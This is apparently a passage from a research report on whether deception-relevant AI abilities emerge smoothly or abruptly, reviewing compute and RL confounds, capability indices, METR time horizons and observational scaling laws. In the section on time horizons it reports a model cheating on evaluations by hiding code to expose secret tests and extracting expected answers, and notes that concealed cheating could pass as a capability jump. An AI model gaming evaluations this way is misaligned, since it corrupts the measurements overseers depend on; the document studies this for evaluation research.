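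GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4.5 but was trained with less compute, so between these two models the score rises with release date and falls as training compute increases. The previous section's limits on transition width would no longer hold, because they assumed that scores never fall as scale rises.

The order also depends on what counts as training compute. Epoch AI's judgment covers only the final training run. If one adds the earlier experiments, GPT-5 probably used more compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Developers can also use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and it isn't clear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

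The range of compute is also narrow. Epoch AI estimates that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The models still improved a great deal in that time. Either abilities rise very steeply with compute or, more plausibly, much of the improvement came from something else.

### One rise, two explanations

Suppose one generation scores 40% on a test of some deception-relevant ability and the next scores 60%. Between them, training compute rose by one decade and the developer added reinforcement learning (RL). Two explanations fit equally well:

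| Gain from compute | Gain from RL | Total gain | Expected gain from another decade of compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| 5 points | 15 points | 20 points | 5 points |

If overseers plan to tighten their controls at 80%, they have one decade of compute left if compute did all the work, and four decades if RL did most of it. The two scores cannot tell them which. In symbols, let the score be

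S = S0 + a·x + b·r

where S0 is the starting score, x is compute in decades, r is the amount of RL, a is the gain per decade of compute and b is the gain per unit of RL. One step up in both gives a + b = 20, a single equation with two unknowns.

More generations don't necessarily help separate the effects of compute and RL. If the developer multiplies compute by ten and adds one unit of RL each time, every step gives the same equation, a + b = 20, where a is the gain from compute and b is the gain from RL. Because the two inputs rise together, a problem statisticians call collinearity, the scores would lie on a straight line that shows only the sum of a and b, even though it might look like strong evidence for a scaling law.

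In practice the factors would not grow in exact proportion, but small deviations do little to separate their effects. Say that the second step adds 1.2 units of RL instead of one. The gain is 20 points again if compute caused all of it, and 23 if RL caused most of it. A score near 50% on a 100-question test has a standard error of about 5 points. Comparing the two gains involves three scores, so the comparison has a standard error of about 12 points, four times the 3-point difference the tester is looking for.

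A release that breaks the pattern is more informative. A model with half an order of magnitude less compute than its predecessor and one more unit of RL should score 10 points lower if only compute matters, and 12.5 points higher if the 5-and-15 split is right. GPT-5 seems to have been such a case, and its gains over GPT-4.5 are good evidence against crediting everything to the compute of the final run. They don't show how much RL contributed, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the amounts and other things changed as well. Estimating the effects of compute and all five confounders means fitting six slopes and a starting score, which takes at least seven models even if every amount is known and there is no noise. Pooling many public models in a regression provides more data, but the factors still need to vary separately.

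### When the factors interact

The equation above also assumes that compute and RL each add a fixed amount. They may instead strengthen each other. Suppose a developer had built and tested all four combinations:

| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Original compute | 40% | 45% |
| Ten times the compute | 45% | 60% |

The public sees only the 40% model and the 60% model. If we count compute first, it contributed 5 points and RL contributed 15, but if we count RL first, those figures are reversed. Both accounts describe the same four models correctly, so even someone with all the data could not give a single answer for how much of the rise came from RL.

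Interactions between compute and algorithms matter a great deal in pre-training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT's FutureTech group, compared the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with its main predecessor, the LSTM. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to match the LSTM at a modest level of performance, and about 29 times less at a better level. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, the factor grew to about 350. Because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, progress can't be cleanly divided between compute and algorithms.

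The other large gain that Gundlach and colleagues identify also depends on scale. Developers who followed the scaling advice of the time put too much of a growing compute budget into parameters and too little into training tokens, a mistake that reduces efficiency slightly in small models and more in large ones. Correcting it improved efficiency by a factor of about 3.7 at 2023 compute budgets. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes together account for 88% of the efficiency gains they reconstructed. The smaller improvements they tested, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding word position, seemed to help by about the same factor at every model size.

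The gains also overlap. Multiplying the gains from testing each change alone in small-scale experiments predicted a 21.7-fold saving over the LSTM, almost three times the measured saving of 7.9-fold.

All of this depends on a large extrapolation, because the biggest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the 2023 figures assume that the same trends continue at far larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. They measured how well models predict text, which is very different from deception, and they left out RL. Still, if architecture and compute interact this strongly, it would be rash to assume that the effects of post-training and compute simply add.

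### What closed models can still show

Users of a closed model send text to a company's service and get text back, but cannot see what happens in between. Michaelov and colleagues describe three problems this creates for research.

A company can change a model without changing its name, or withdraw it. On a test of recognizing prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions, and those versions of GPT-3.5 are no longer available. Once a company retires a model, nobody can retest it with a better harness, so an unfair comparison between generations may never be corrected.

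Changes in a deception score are hard to attribute to the model because the service may also include a hidden system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model), web search, hidden reasoning, and filters that block or alter the output. A new filter that catches obvious lies would lower the score even if the model stayed the same.

Closed services return little besides text. Many of the finer scores that might reveal gradual improvement, including the Brier score, require the probabilities a model assigns to particular answers. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now retired, that has provided these probabilities for answers chosen by the researcher. Researchers can instead ask the model the question directly, but this favors larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, which are better at answering questions of any kind.

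If a closed model deceives someone in a test, that is still useful evidence that some system can do it, even if nobody can say which component was responsible. A closed model's high score can also serve as a rough upper baseline for comparing more open models, though the baseline may shift.

Emergence is harder to establish, because it also requires showing that the smaller model lacked the ability. A closed model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks an ability, since a poor prompt, an unsuitable harness or a filter can also cause failure. For example, Sol's 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games looked like a limit of the model until OpenAI raised the score by changing two settings.

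Open weights solve much of this. A researcher can keep a fixed copy, run it without filters and see every output probability. But to find out why one open model outperforms another, they may also need the training data, saved checkpoints and several training runs with different seeds, which most developers don't release.

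## Fitting trends to the frontier record

Despite these problems, researchers regularly fit trend lines to successive frontier releases, and the most careful attempts show how much the record can reveal about the shape of a trend. These attempts all measure general capability, mostly in programming and mathematics. None includes a test of deception, so their growth rates and turning points do not carry over to deception. Their methods would still apply, with the same weaknesses, because anyone who plotted deception scores for the same models would face the same choices with less data. The trends also track capability by release date instead of scale, so even a perfect fit could not give a transition width.

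### Capability indices and time horizons

A single benchmark covers too narrow a range of difficulty to show a long trend. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test, and strong ones all score near 100% on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that scores follow the same logistic curve as in the spacing examples, written here as σ:

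score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This lets them compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. The zero point is arbitrary because adding a constant to every C and D changes none of the predictions. The size of a unit is also arbitrary. On the current scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

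METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The formula is nearly the same:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and β is the slope. A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

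### Eight curves for four metrics

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight curves to each of four metrics. These are the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, its own index of several mathematics benchmarks, and a metric from WeirdML V2. Exponential growth in the time horizon is a straight line in its logarithm. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. In the table, y is the metric, t is the time in years since the first model, and the other letters are constants to fit.

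| Curve | Form | Progress it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | a possible jump and a change of pace |
| Piecewise linear | one line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | a possible change of pace |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | steady acceleration |
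| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | a + b·exp(ct) | growth that compounds |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | growth without limit by a fixed date |

Curves with more parameters usually fit past data better, so the researchers scored each curve on data they had held back. They used expanding-window cross-validation, first fitting each curve to the earliest models, with at least four or five data points. They then measured its error on later models, added the next model to the fit and repeated the process. Their main measure was the typical error over the following six months. They did this with four versions of the record, including one limited to models that set a new high on release and one limited to the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their broad conclusions held for all four.

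Epoch AI then checked whether the winning curve depended on individual data points. It dropped one model at a time (or, in versions with a value for every day, a block of 10% of the days) and compared the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. With 20 models or fewer, dropping one influential model is enough to put a curve in that set. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

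The reasoning split, which gives reasoning models and other models separate trend lines, fit best on three of the four metrics. The line for reasoning models starts higher, in effect a one-off jump, and rises two to three times as steeply. With data up to the summer of 2026, Epoch AI estimates growth of 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest. But several accelerating curves fit nearly as well on each metric, and the researchers say they cannot determine a precise growth rate. It is therefore unclear whether even general capability has changed smoothly or abruptly, since the best-fitting model includes a jump and its close competitors do not.

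The winning curve also relies on hindsight. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because there weren't any. The label "reasoning model" is also loose. Developers began to use more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months, so we can't separate their effects using the release record. The comparison provides little evidence about a slowdown, since the last five curves in the table can only run straight or speed up.

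WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. The researchers suggest that the benchmark's tight limits on attempts and tools differ from the conditions in which developers have recently trained models. They also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change of pace.

Epoch AI's earlier analyses dated the acceleration to different months, finding a 90% speedup in the ECI in April 2024 and a 40% speedup in METR's horizons in October 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the estimated speedup in the ECI. Either something other than reasoning models started the acceleration, or the method cannot date it that precisely.

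Ho and colleagues tested how often such a method raises a false alarm by simulating records in which models improved at a constant rate, then looking for a bend. On average, they found an acceleration in 38% of these records, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would therefore multiply the odds of one by only about 2.6 (1 divided by 0.38). In the real record, the pace after the bend was 1.95 times the earlier pace, just short of the twofold threshold they had set.

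### An exponential or an S-curve

METR's time horizons grew roughly exponentially from 2019, doubling about every seven months at first and about every four months more recently. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the 15 record-setting models in METR's data. The curve reaches its inflection point, after which growth slows, on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

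Ge and colleagues themselves say that this comparison is less impressive than it looks. Their curve has an extra parameter, and they tested both curves on the same data they had used to fit them. They also minimized the error in the horizon itself, while METR minimized the error in its logarithm. Suppose a curve overestimates a 100-minute horizon by 10% and a one-minute horizon by a factor of five. In minutes, the squared errors are 100 and 16, so the error on the stronger model counts for more. In logarithms, they are about 0.01 and 2.6, so nearly all the error comes from the weaker model. The S-curve describes the latest few models well, while the exponential is a good fit to the whole history.

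METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. The left half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so when only that half has been observed, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Ge and colleagues agree that the data alone cannot rule out either shape. They say they want to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to offer their own forecast.

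The simple S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can hardly be above four and a half hours. But METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR had enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime, so the two measurements are only loosely comparable. Even so, the simple S-curve now looks wrong.

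Ge and colleagues also propose a fuller model, which multiplies an S-curve for base models by another for reasoning. The inflection points are in November 2024 and June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves can keep growing at a gradually declining exponential rate until the last inflection point, then level off. The model's forecast diverges from METR's exponential only around July 2026.

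METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on a report in The Information, states that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons still double roughly every 3.6 months. If so, the leveling-off did not happen when predicted. But the fuller model also allows a new breakthrough to add another S-curve, so it is compatible with almost any continued growth.

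### One model, several horizons

A model's estimated horizon depends heavily on analysis choices, especially for the newest models. In March, METR (2026) corrected its fitting procedure, which had penalized steep curves and so made all of them too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length, so the correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

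The same post reports how other reasonable choices would change the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model METR had measured at the time:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Success assumed on every task shorter than 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the human task times | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
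| Private tasks only, with the adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

Crediting the model with more successes on easy tasks shortens its estimated horizon. The logistic formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the fitted curve and extend it toward longer tasks. The suite had no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve at the long end. The human completion times are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

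The choice of test tasks can determine whether a release looks like a jump. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks later with a horizon of 12 hours. If horizons double every four months, five hours should grow to about seven and a half in ten weeks, so Opus 4.6 is well above the trend. On the private tasks alone, however, it is almost exactly on the trend. Dropping the public tasks usually changes a model's horizon by only 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6 did extremely well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. METR saw no sign that it had memorized them. METR regards the mix of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in either direction.

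A bigger problem appeared in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
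| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The lowest would put Sol level with Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, which would look like a plateau, while the highest would look like a sudden jump. The highest is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about 18 months of progress at the four-month rate.

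### Why the vertical axis matters

The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as the step from 20 to 30, but equal steps in a capability score may not be equal steps in capability, even if the score is measured perfectly. A higher score is good evidence that a model is better, but it is a poor guide to how much better. Whether a trend is smooth, abrupt or accelerating depends on the distances between scores, and therefore on the scale.

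The two formulas above make this precise. Let E = exp(C) and F = exp(D). The ECI formula then becomes

score = E^α / (E^α + F^α)

The two versions predict the same score as each other for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could favor one over the other. But a straight line in C is an exponential curve in E. METR's formula has the form that uses E, with the horizon h in place of E and the task length t in place of F. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with the ECI (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The steady rise in the ECI and the exponential rise in time horizons therefore largely reflect the same progress.

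The choice of scale also affects how large the gain from a single release appears. On the ECI, Opus 4.6 is 5 points above Opus 4.5, a modest step given that Opus 4.5 is 24 points above GPT-4. In hours of human work, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is larger than all earlier progress combined.

Time horizons have the advantage of being measured in hours of work, a natural unit with a true zero, but the length of a task depends on who does it. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and says that somebody who already knew the work would often be faster. People also tend to take disproportionately longer as problems get harder for them, so exponential growth in hours may reflect this pattern as much as improvement in AI.

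Ho and colleagues make a more modest case for the ECI. They gave their model no information about dates or compute, and the frontier still came out as a nearly straight line over time. The rankings broadly match users' experience, and the index predicts most individual benchmark scores fairly well. They concede that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means, and that one number cannot capture every skill. For example, Anthropic's models do better on coding tests than the index predicts and worse on a test that uses images.

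Some findings depend only on the order of the models, so they hold however the scale is stretched or squeezed. One is the lead of reasoning models. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and its best model without reasoning, GPT-4.5, scored 137.6 two months later. The claim that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as models without reasoning may not hold on another scale, because the two groups mostly occupy different parts of the scale and a different one could stretch one part more than the other.

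The ECI and METR's time horizon both bend upward in 2024, but this could be partly because the tests changed, so their agreement is weaker evidence of faster progress than it seems. Since 2024, benchmark builders have concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, where reasoning models are strongest. Newer benchmarks may also separate good models from slightly better ones more sharply, which would make steady progress look faster. The longer software tasks in METR's suite may differ from its very short ones in the same way.

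### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies sudden advances in the history of technology, sizes a jump by asking how many years of progress at the earlier rate it was worth. For a rise above the previous record,

size in years = rise / earlier rate − time since the previous record

The answer is easy to understand and does not depend on the scale's zero point or unit, because the rise and the rate use the same units. It still depends on the scale's shape, and it requires enough earlier models to establish a rate.

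The first reasoning models are a useful test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the previous ECI record of 130.0 in June 2024, and OpenAI's o1-mini reached 136.6 twelve weeks later. The table applies the formula to this 6.6-point rise, using Epoch AI's scores and three possible values for the earlier rate.

| Source of the earlier rate | Points a year | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 2 years |
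| All record-setting non-reasoning models up to early 2025 | 6 | 10 to 11 months |
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 4 months |

Because so few models precede the jump, its estimated size varies sixfold with the choice of starting point. The scores are also uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, so the jump could equal anywhere from 3 to 13 months of progress at six points a year.

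The measure would work even worse for an ability that starts from nothing. If every model scores zero on a deception test for three years and the next one scores 30%, the earlier rate is zero and the measure gives an infinitely large jump. If the earlier models had in fact improved, but too little for the test to detect, the true figure would be finite.

Adding models to the record can also show that an apparent jump was a change in the rate of progress. In November 2026, METR reported on its review of internal data at Anthropic, including unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), progress on Anthropic's own index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump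 at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but that the internal models rule this out. Outsiders can't check this fully, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

### From general capability to deception

Epoch AI found the acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. That makes these subjects easy targets for reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI cautions that other areas may not have sped up as much. METR's November update supports this caution. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring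 philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that the length of real research tasks that AI can complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

Deception-relevant abilities do not fit neatly on either side of this line. Whether a conversation is a test has a definite answer, but developers have little reason to reward models for finding it. Keeping a false story consistent through a long exchange looks more like the judgment tasks, because success depends on what another person notices. These abilities may have kept pace with the 2024 acceleration, lagged behind it or changed independently of it, and a capability index cannot show which.

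However, deception can distort the capability record. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon stayed near 11 hours under METR's standard rule only because METR caught the cheating. A model that cheated as often without being caught would have received credit for those tasks and a horizon above 270 hours. Better concealment could therefore look like an abrupt leap in software engineering on a chart of general capability.

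## Correcting for differences by pooling many public models

Frontier releases are too few and too different from one another to establish whether an ability emerges smoothly or abruptly, but developers have also published hundreds of open-weight models. If researchers can estimate how much each developer's training recipe shifts its models' scores, they can correct for that and place every model on one curve of score against size, which fills in the gaps between sizes. This is the strongest argument that public models can show how an ability emerges.

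The correction can be large. Microsoft's Phi-1.5 and Meta's Llama-2 7B both scored 44% on MMLU, but Llama-2 7B used about 72 times as much training compute (not counting the compute used to generate Phi-1.5's synthetic training text). BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, used about 330 times as much compute as Phi-1.5 and scored 31%. These figures come from the data behind *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), the best-known attempt to make the correction.

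### From a table of scores to a single curve

Ruan and colleagues started with the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. (Instruction-tuned models in a separate analysis bring the total to about 100.) They then applied principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted combinations of the benchmark scores that capture most of the differences between models. Three combinations captured about 97% of the variation, and the first, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80%. The second emphasizes mathematics and coding, and the third mostly programming. Each model can therefore be summarized by three numbers, written together as S.

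The next step allows each family its own efficiency in turning compute into capability:

S = θ·log C + ν

Here C is training compute, and each family has its own θ, the gain per tenfold increase in compute, and ν, its head start. Within each family, the first component followed such a line closely (R² above 0.9).

Finally, a logistic curve links capability to the score on a particular task:

score = σ(β·S + α)

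Each task has its own weights β and constant α, which are the same for every model family. A code model and a general model with the same value of β·S should therefore get the same score on a task, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. Researchers can fit this last equation without knowing the models' training compute, so they can include closed models such as GPT-4.

To make the results easier to read, Ruan and colleagues convert β·S + α into Llama-2-equivalent compute, the amount of training compute a Llama-2 model would need to match a given model on that task. This figure is far higher than the actual training compute for Phi-1.5 and lower for BLOOM.

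### Forecasting abilities once called emergent

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on tasks Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. They fitted the curves to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and forecast the scores of the other 30. For arithmetic, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that, because many of the smaller models were already nearly perfect, and dropped the mathematics benchmark from the table. The forecasts closely matched the stronger models' scores, with much lower errors than forecasts based on training compute or parameter count. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with similar success.

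The published formulas give the steepness of each curve, and so its transition width (4.39 divided by the steepness).

| Task | Steepness per decade | Transition width, in decades | Llama-2-equivalent compute at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 5.50 | 0.8 | 4 × 10²² FLOP |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.22 | 2.0 | 1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Questions in Persian | 2.32 | 1.9 | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
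| Unscrambling words | 2.00 | 2.2 | 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Three of the four climbs span about two decades (factors of ten), wide enough for several models from a single family to fall within them. The subtraction climb is narrower and would fit inside the 1.13-decade gap between the two largest GPT-3 models. If the curves are right, these abilities looked abrupt in 2022 mainly because there were too few models.

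The method also successfully forecast GPT-4's performance from weaker models on two benchmarks that test models as agents. These tasks take many steps, so they resemble deception more than arithmetic does. In a harder test on one of the benchmarks, which held out a fifth of the models, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

On transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the forecast showed a rise but did not match the actual trend. Wei had cited this task as a jump that remains when the metric is changed. Ruan and colleagues suspect that their benchmarks do not cover the skills it needs. The forecast for Persian questions had wide error bars because few of the weaker models scored above guessing. An overseer trying to forecast a deception-relevant ability before any model has it would have the same problem.

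### What later work confirmed and changed

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, extended this approach to about 5,000 existing evaluations and 2,400 new ones, but they asked how well a model can do after post-training, given the compute used to pre-train its base model. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted the score that 98% of models at a given compute level fall below.

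They also compared a logistic curve with other shapes, which Ruan and colleagues had not done. These were a constant, which does not vary with compute, a staircase, which has a separate level for each range of compute, and a flexible spline, which can bend at any point but never falls. They fitted each shape to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. The loss in the table is an error score that, for a 98% boundary, penalizes a prediction that is too low 49 times as heavily as one that is too high. Calibration error is how far the share of models under the curve is from 98%.

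| Shape | Loss on later models (× 10⁻³) | Calibration error on later models |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6.23 | 3.6% |
| Staircase | 5.00 | 2.8% |
| Flexible spline | 4.92 | 2.4% |
| Logistic | 4.93 | 2.2% |

The spline could have bent sharply but fit almost no better than the logistic curve, which supports the logistic curve. But the staircase's loss was only about 1% higher, so these data barely distinguish a smooth climb from a series of steps. The staircase might have fit better still if Zhang and colleagues had placed the steps where scores seemed to jump. They also tested only within ranges of compute that the earlier models had covered. Their results therefore measure how well a curve holds up over time and do not repeat the earlier test of forecasting large models from small ones.

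The curves were well calibrated on four of the six benchmarks, with errors within 2 percentage points. Hard mathematics was the main exception. In a related statistical model based on parameter count, the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter AI model rose from 3% at the start of the record to 94% at the end. An ability can therefore go from nearly absent to reliable with no increase in model size, and a curve fitted to the early models would not have predicted this.

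Zhang and colleagues also found three components that explain about 95% of the variation. Only the first clearly rose with compute, and the other two were nearly flat. Ruan and colleagues had found that the second and third components also generally rise with compute, though less consistently. If a deception-relevant ability depends mostly on one of those two, better training recipes may improve it more than scale does.

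### Dividing the credit among 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, keep compute on the horizontal axis and correct for developer and release date instead. Their data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, scored on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They fit

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log C + δ + ν + ε

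Here y is the score after a correction for guessing, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. C is training compute, δ depends on which of three periods the model was released in, ν depends on its developer, and ε is the model's residual.

The terms δ and ν are fixed effects, which give each period and each developer its own starting level. A developer's fixed effect removes the influence of anything the developer does equally well in all its models, such as preparing clean data, even if outsiders don't know about it. A period's fixed effect removes improvements that the whole field shares. These corrections are useful when companies disclose so little.

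The fixed effects correct only for differences between companies and between periods. Suppose a company releases two models in the same period, and gives the larger one ten times the compute and better post-training. Both models have the same δ and ν, so the regression can only attribute the difference between them to compute or leave it in ε. If companies usually give their largest models the best post-training, β will be too high. A new technique that one company adopts halfway through the record causes a similar problem, because ν is an average over all that company's models and doesn't capture the change.

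In the full sample, ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which implies a transition width of about 5.6 decades. The transition is this wide partly because MMLU-Pro averages over many subjects. Shared progress between the first and last periods had the same effect as using 7.5 times the compute. Among major developers, the slope is 1.10 for models below the median compute and 0.47 for those above it. A single logistic curve would have the same slope for both groups, so it fits only approximately.

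Mertens and colleagues divide the credit with a Shapley decomposition, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. In the earlier example, where compute and reinforcement learning got 5 and 15 points or the reverse depending on the order, each would get 10. This convention treats the factors evenly, but it does not show which one caused the difference in scores. Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all the models and 45% among major developers. Nearly half of the variation in the full sample remains unexplained.

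The better-known finding, that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a separate calculation for the top-scoring models. Compute accounts for 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The table shows how the regression breaks down the improvement in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. It also shows the breakdown from a rerun that excludes models whose compute is only a third-party estimate and ends with DeepSeek V3.

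| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −0.7 |

Compute is the largest positive item in both columns, but half as large in the second. The second column adds up to only 1.2, while the two models' scores imply a rise of about 1.8, so its figures should be read with some caution. The first column depends on an estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the true figure were a tenth of that and the slope stayed the same, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and GPT-4.5 would look much less inefficient.

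MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), summarizing the result, attributes 80 to 90% of frontier performance to "scale alone". That claim is too strong for a regression on models that differ in many other ways. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because their data do not record the compute these models use to answer. They report that frontier progress depends less on scale when these models are included. The estimate therefore mostly omits the change in post-training that matters most for recent models.

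### How pooling can hide a step

Models from the same company still differ a great deal after the corrections for developer and date. Mertens and colleagues find that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency uses its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th percentile, a spread of 1.6 orders of magnitude.

Suppose an ability appears all at once, at the same effective compute in every model. Among models with the same actual compute, only the more efficient ones would have it. As actual compute rises, the share of models with the ability would climb from 10% to 90% over the same 1.6 decades. A regression on actual compute would therefore show a smooth rise, even though the ability appears abruptly as effective compute increases.

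Ruan and colleagues reduce this problem by lining models up by benchmark scores, but errors in lining them up also make an abrupt step look more gradual. If Llama-2-equivalent compute were typically off by a factor of two, a perfect step would appear as a climb about 0.8 decades wide, the same as the width for three-digit subtraction. So if the lining up is noisy, the width in the table is an upper limit.

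The logistic curve also biases the result, because it always has some width, however steep it is, and cannot rise in two separate jumps. A smooth curve fitted to all the models at once is therefore not evidence that the ability emerged smoothly. If a curve fitted only to models near the bottom of the climb correctly forecasts the rest, that is evidence of smoothness, because a sudden step could not be forecast from those early models.

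### Whether the benchmarks cover deception

None of the three studies includes a test of deception. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which models differ most on the chosen benchmarks, so S does not capture abilities that vary independently of those benchmarks. The closest benchmark in Ruan and colleagues' table is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods. In EleutherAI's Pythia suite, TruthfulQA scores fall from 48% at 70 million parameters to 33% at 12 billion. However, repeating a popular myth is not lying, and it is weak evidence of whether a model could keep a false story consistent.

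The fitted weights also don't show what an ability consists of. For three-digit subtraction, the largest weight goes to a multilingual test of working out what pronouns refer to, while the English version of the same test gets a negative weight. This is not a plausible account of how models subtract. The weights only need to put the models in the right order, so a forecast of deception could succeed or fail for reasons that are just as hard to interpret.

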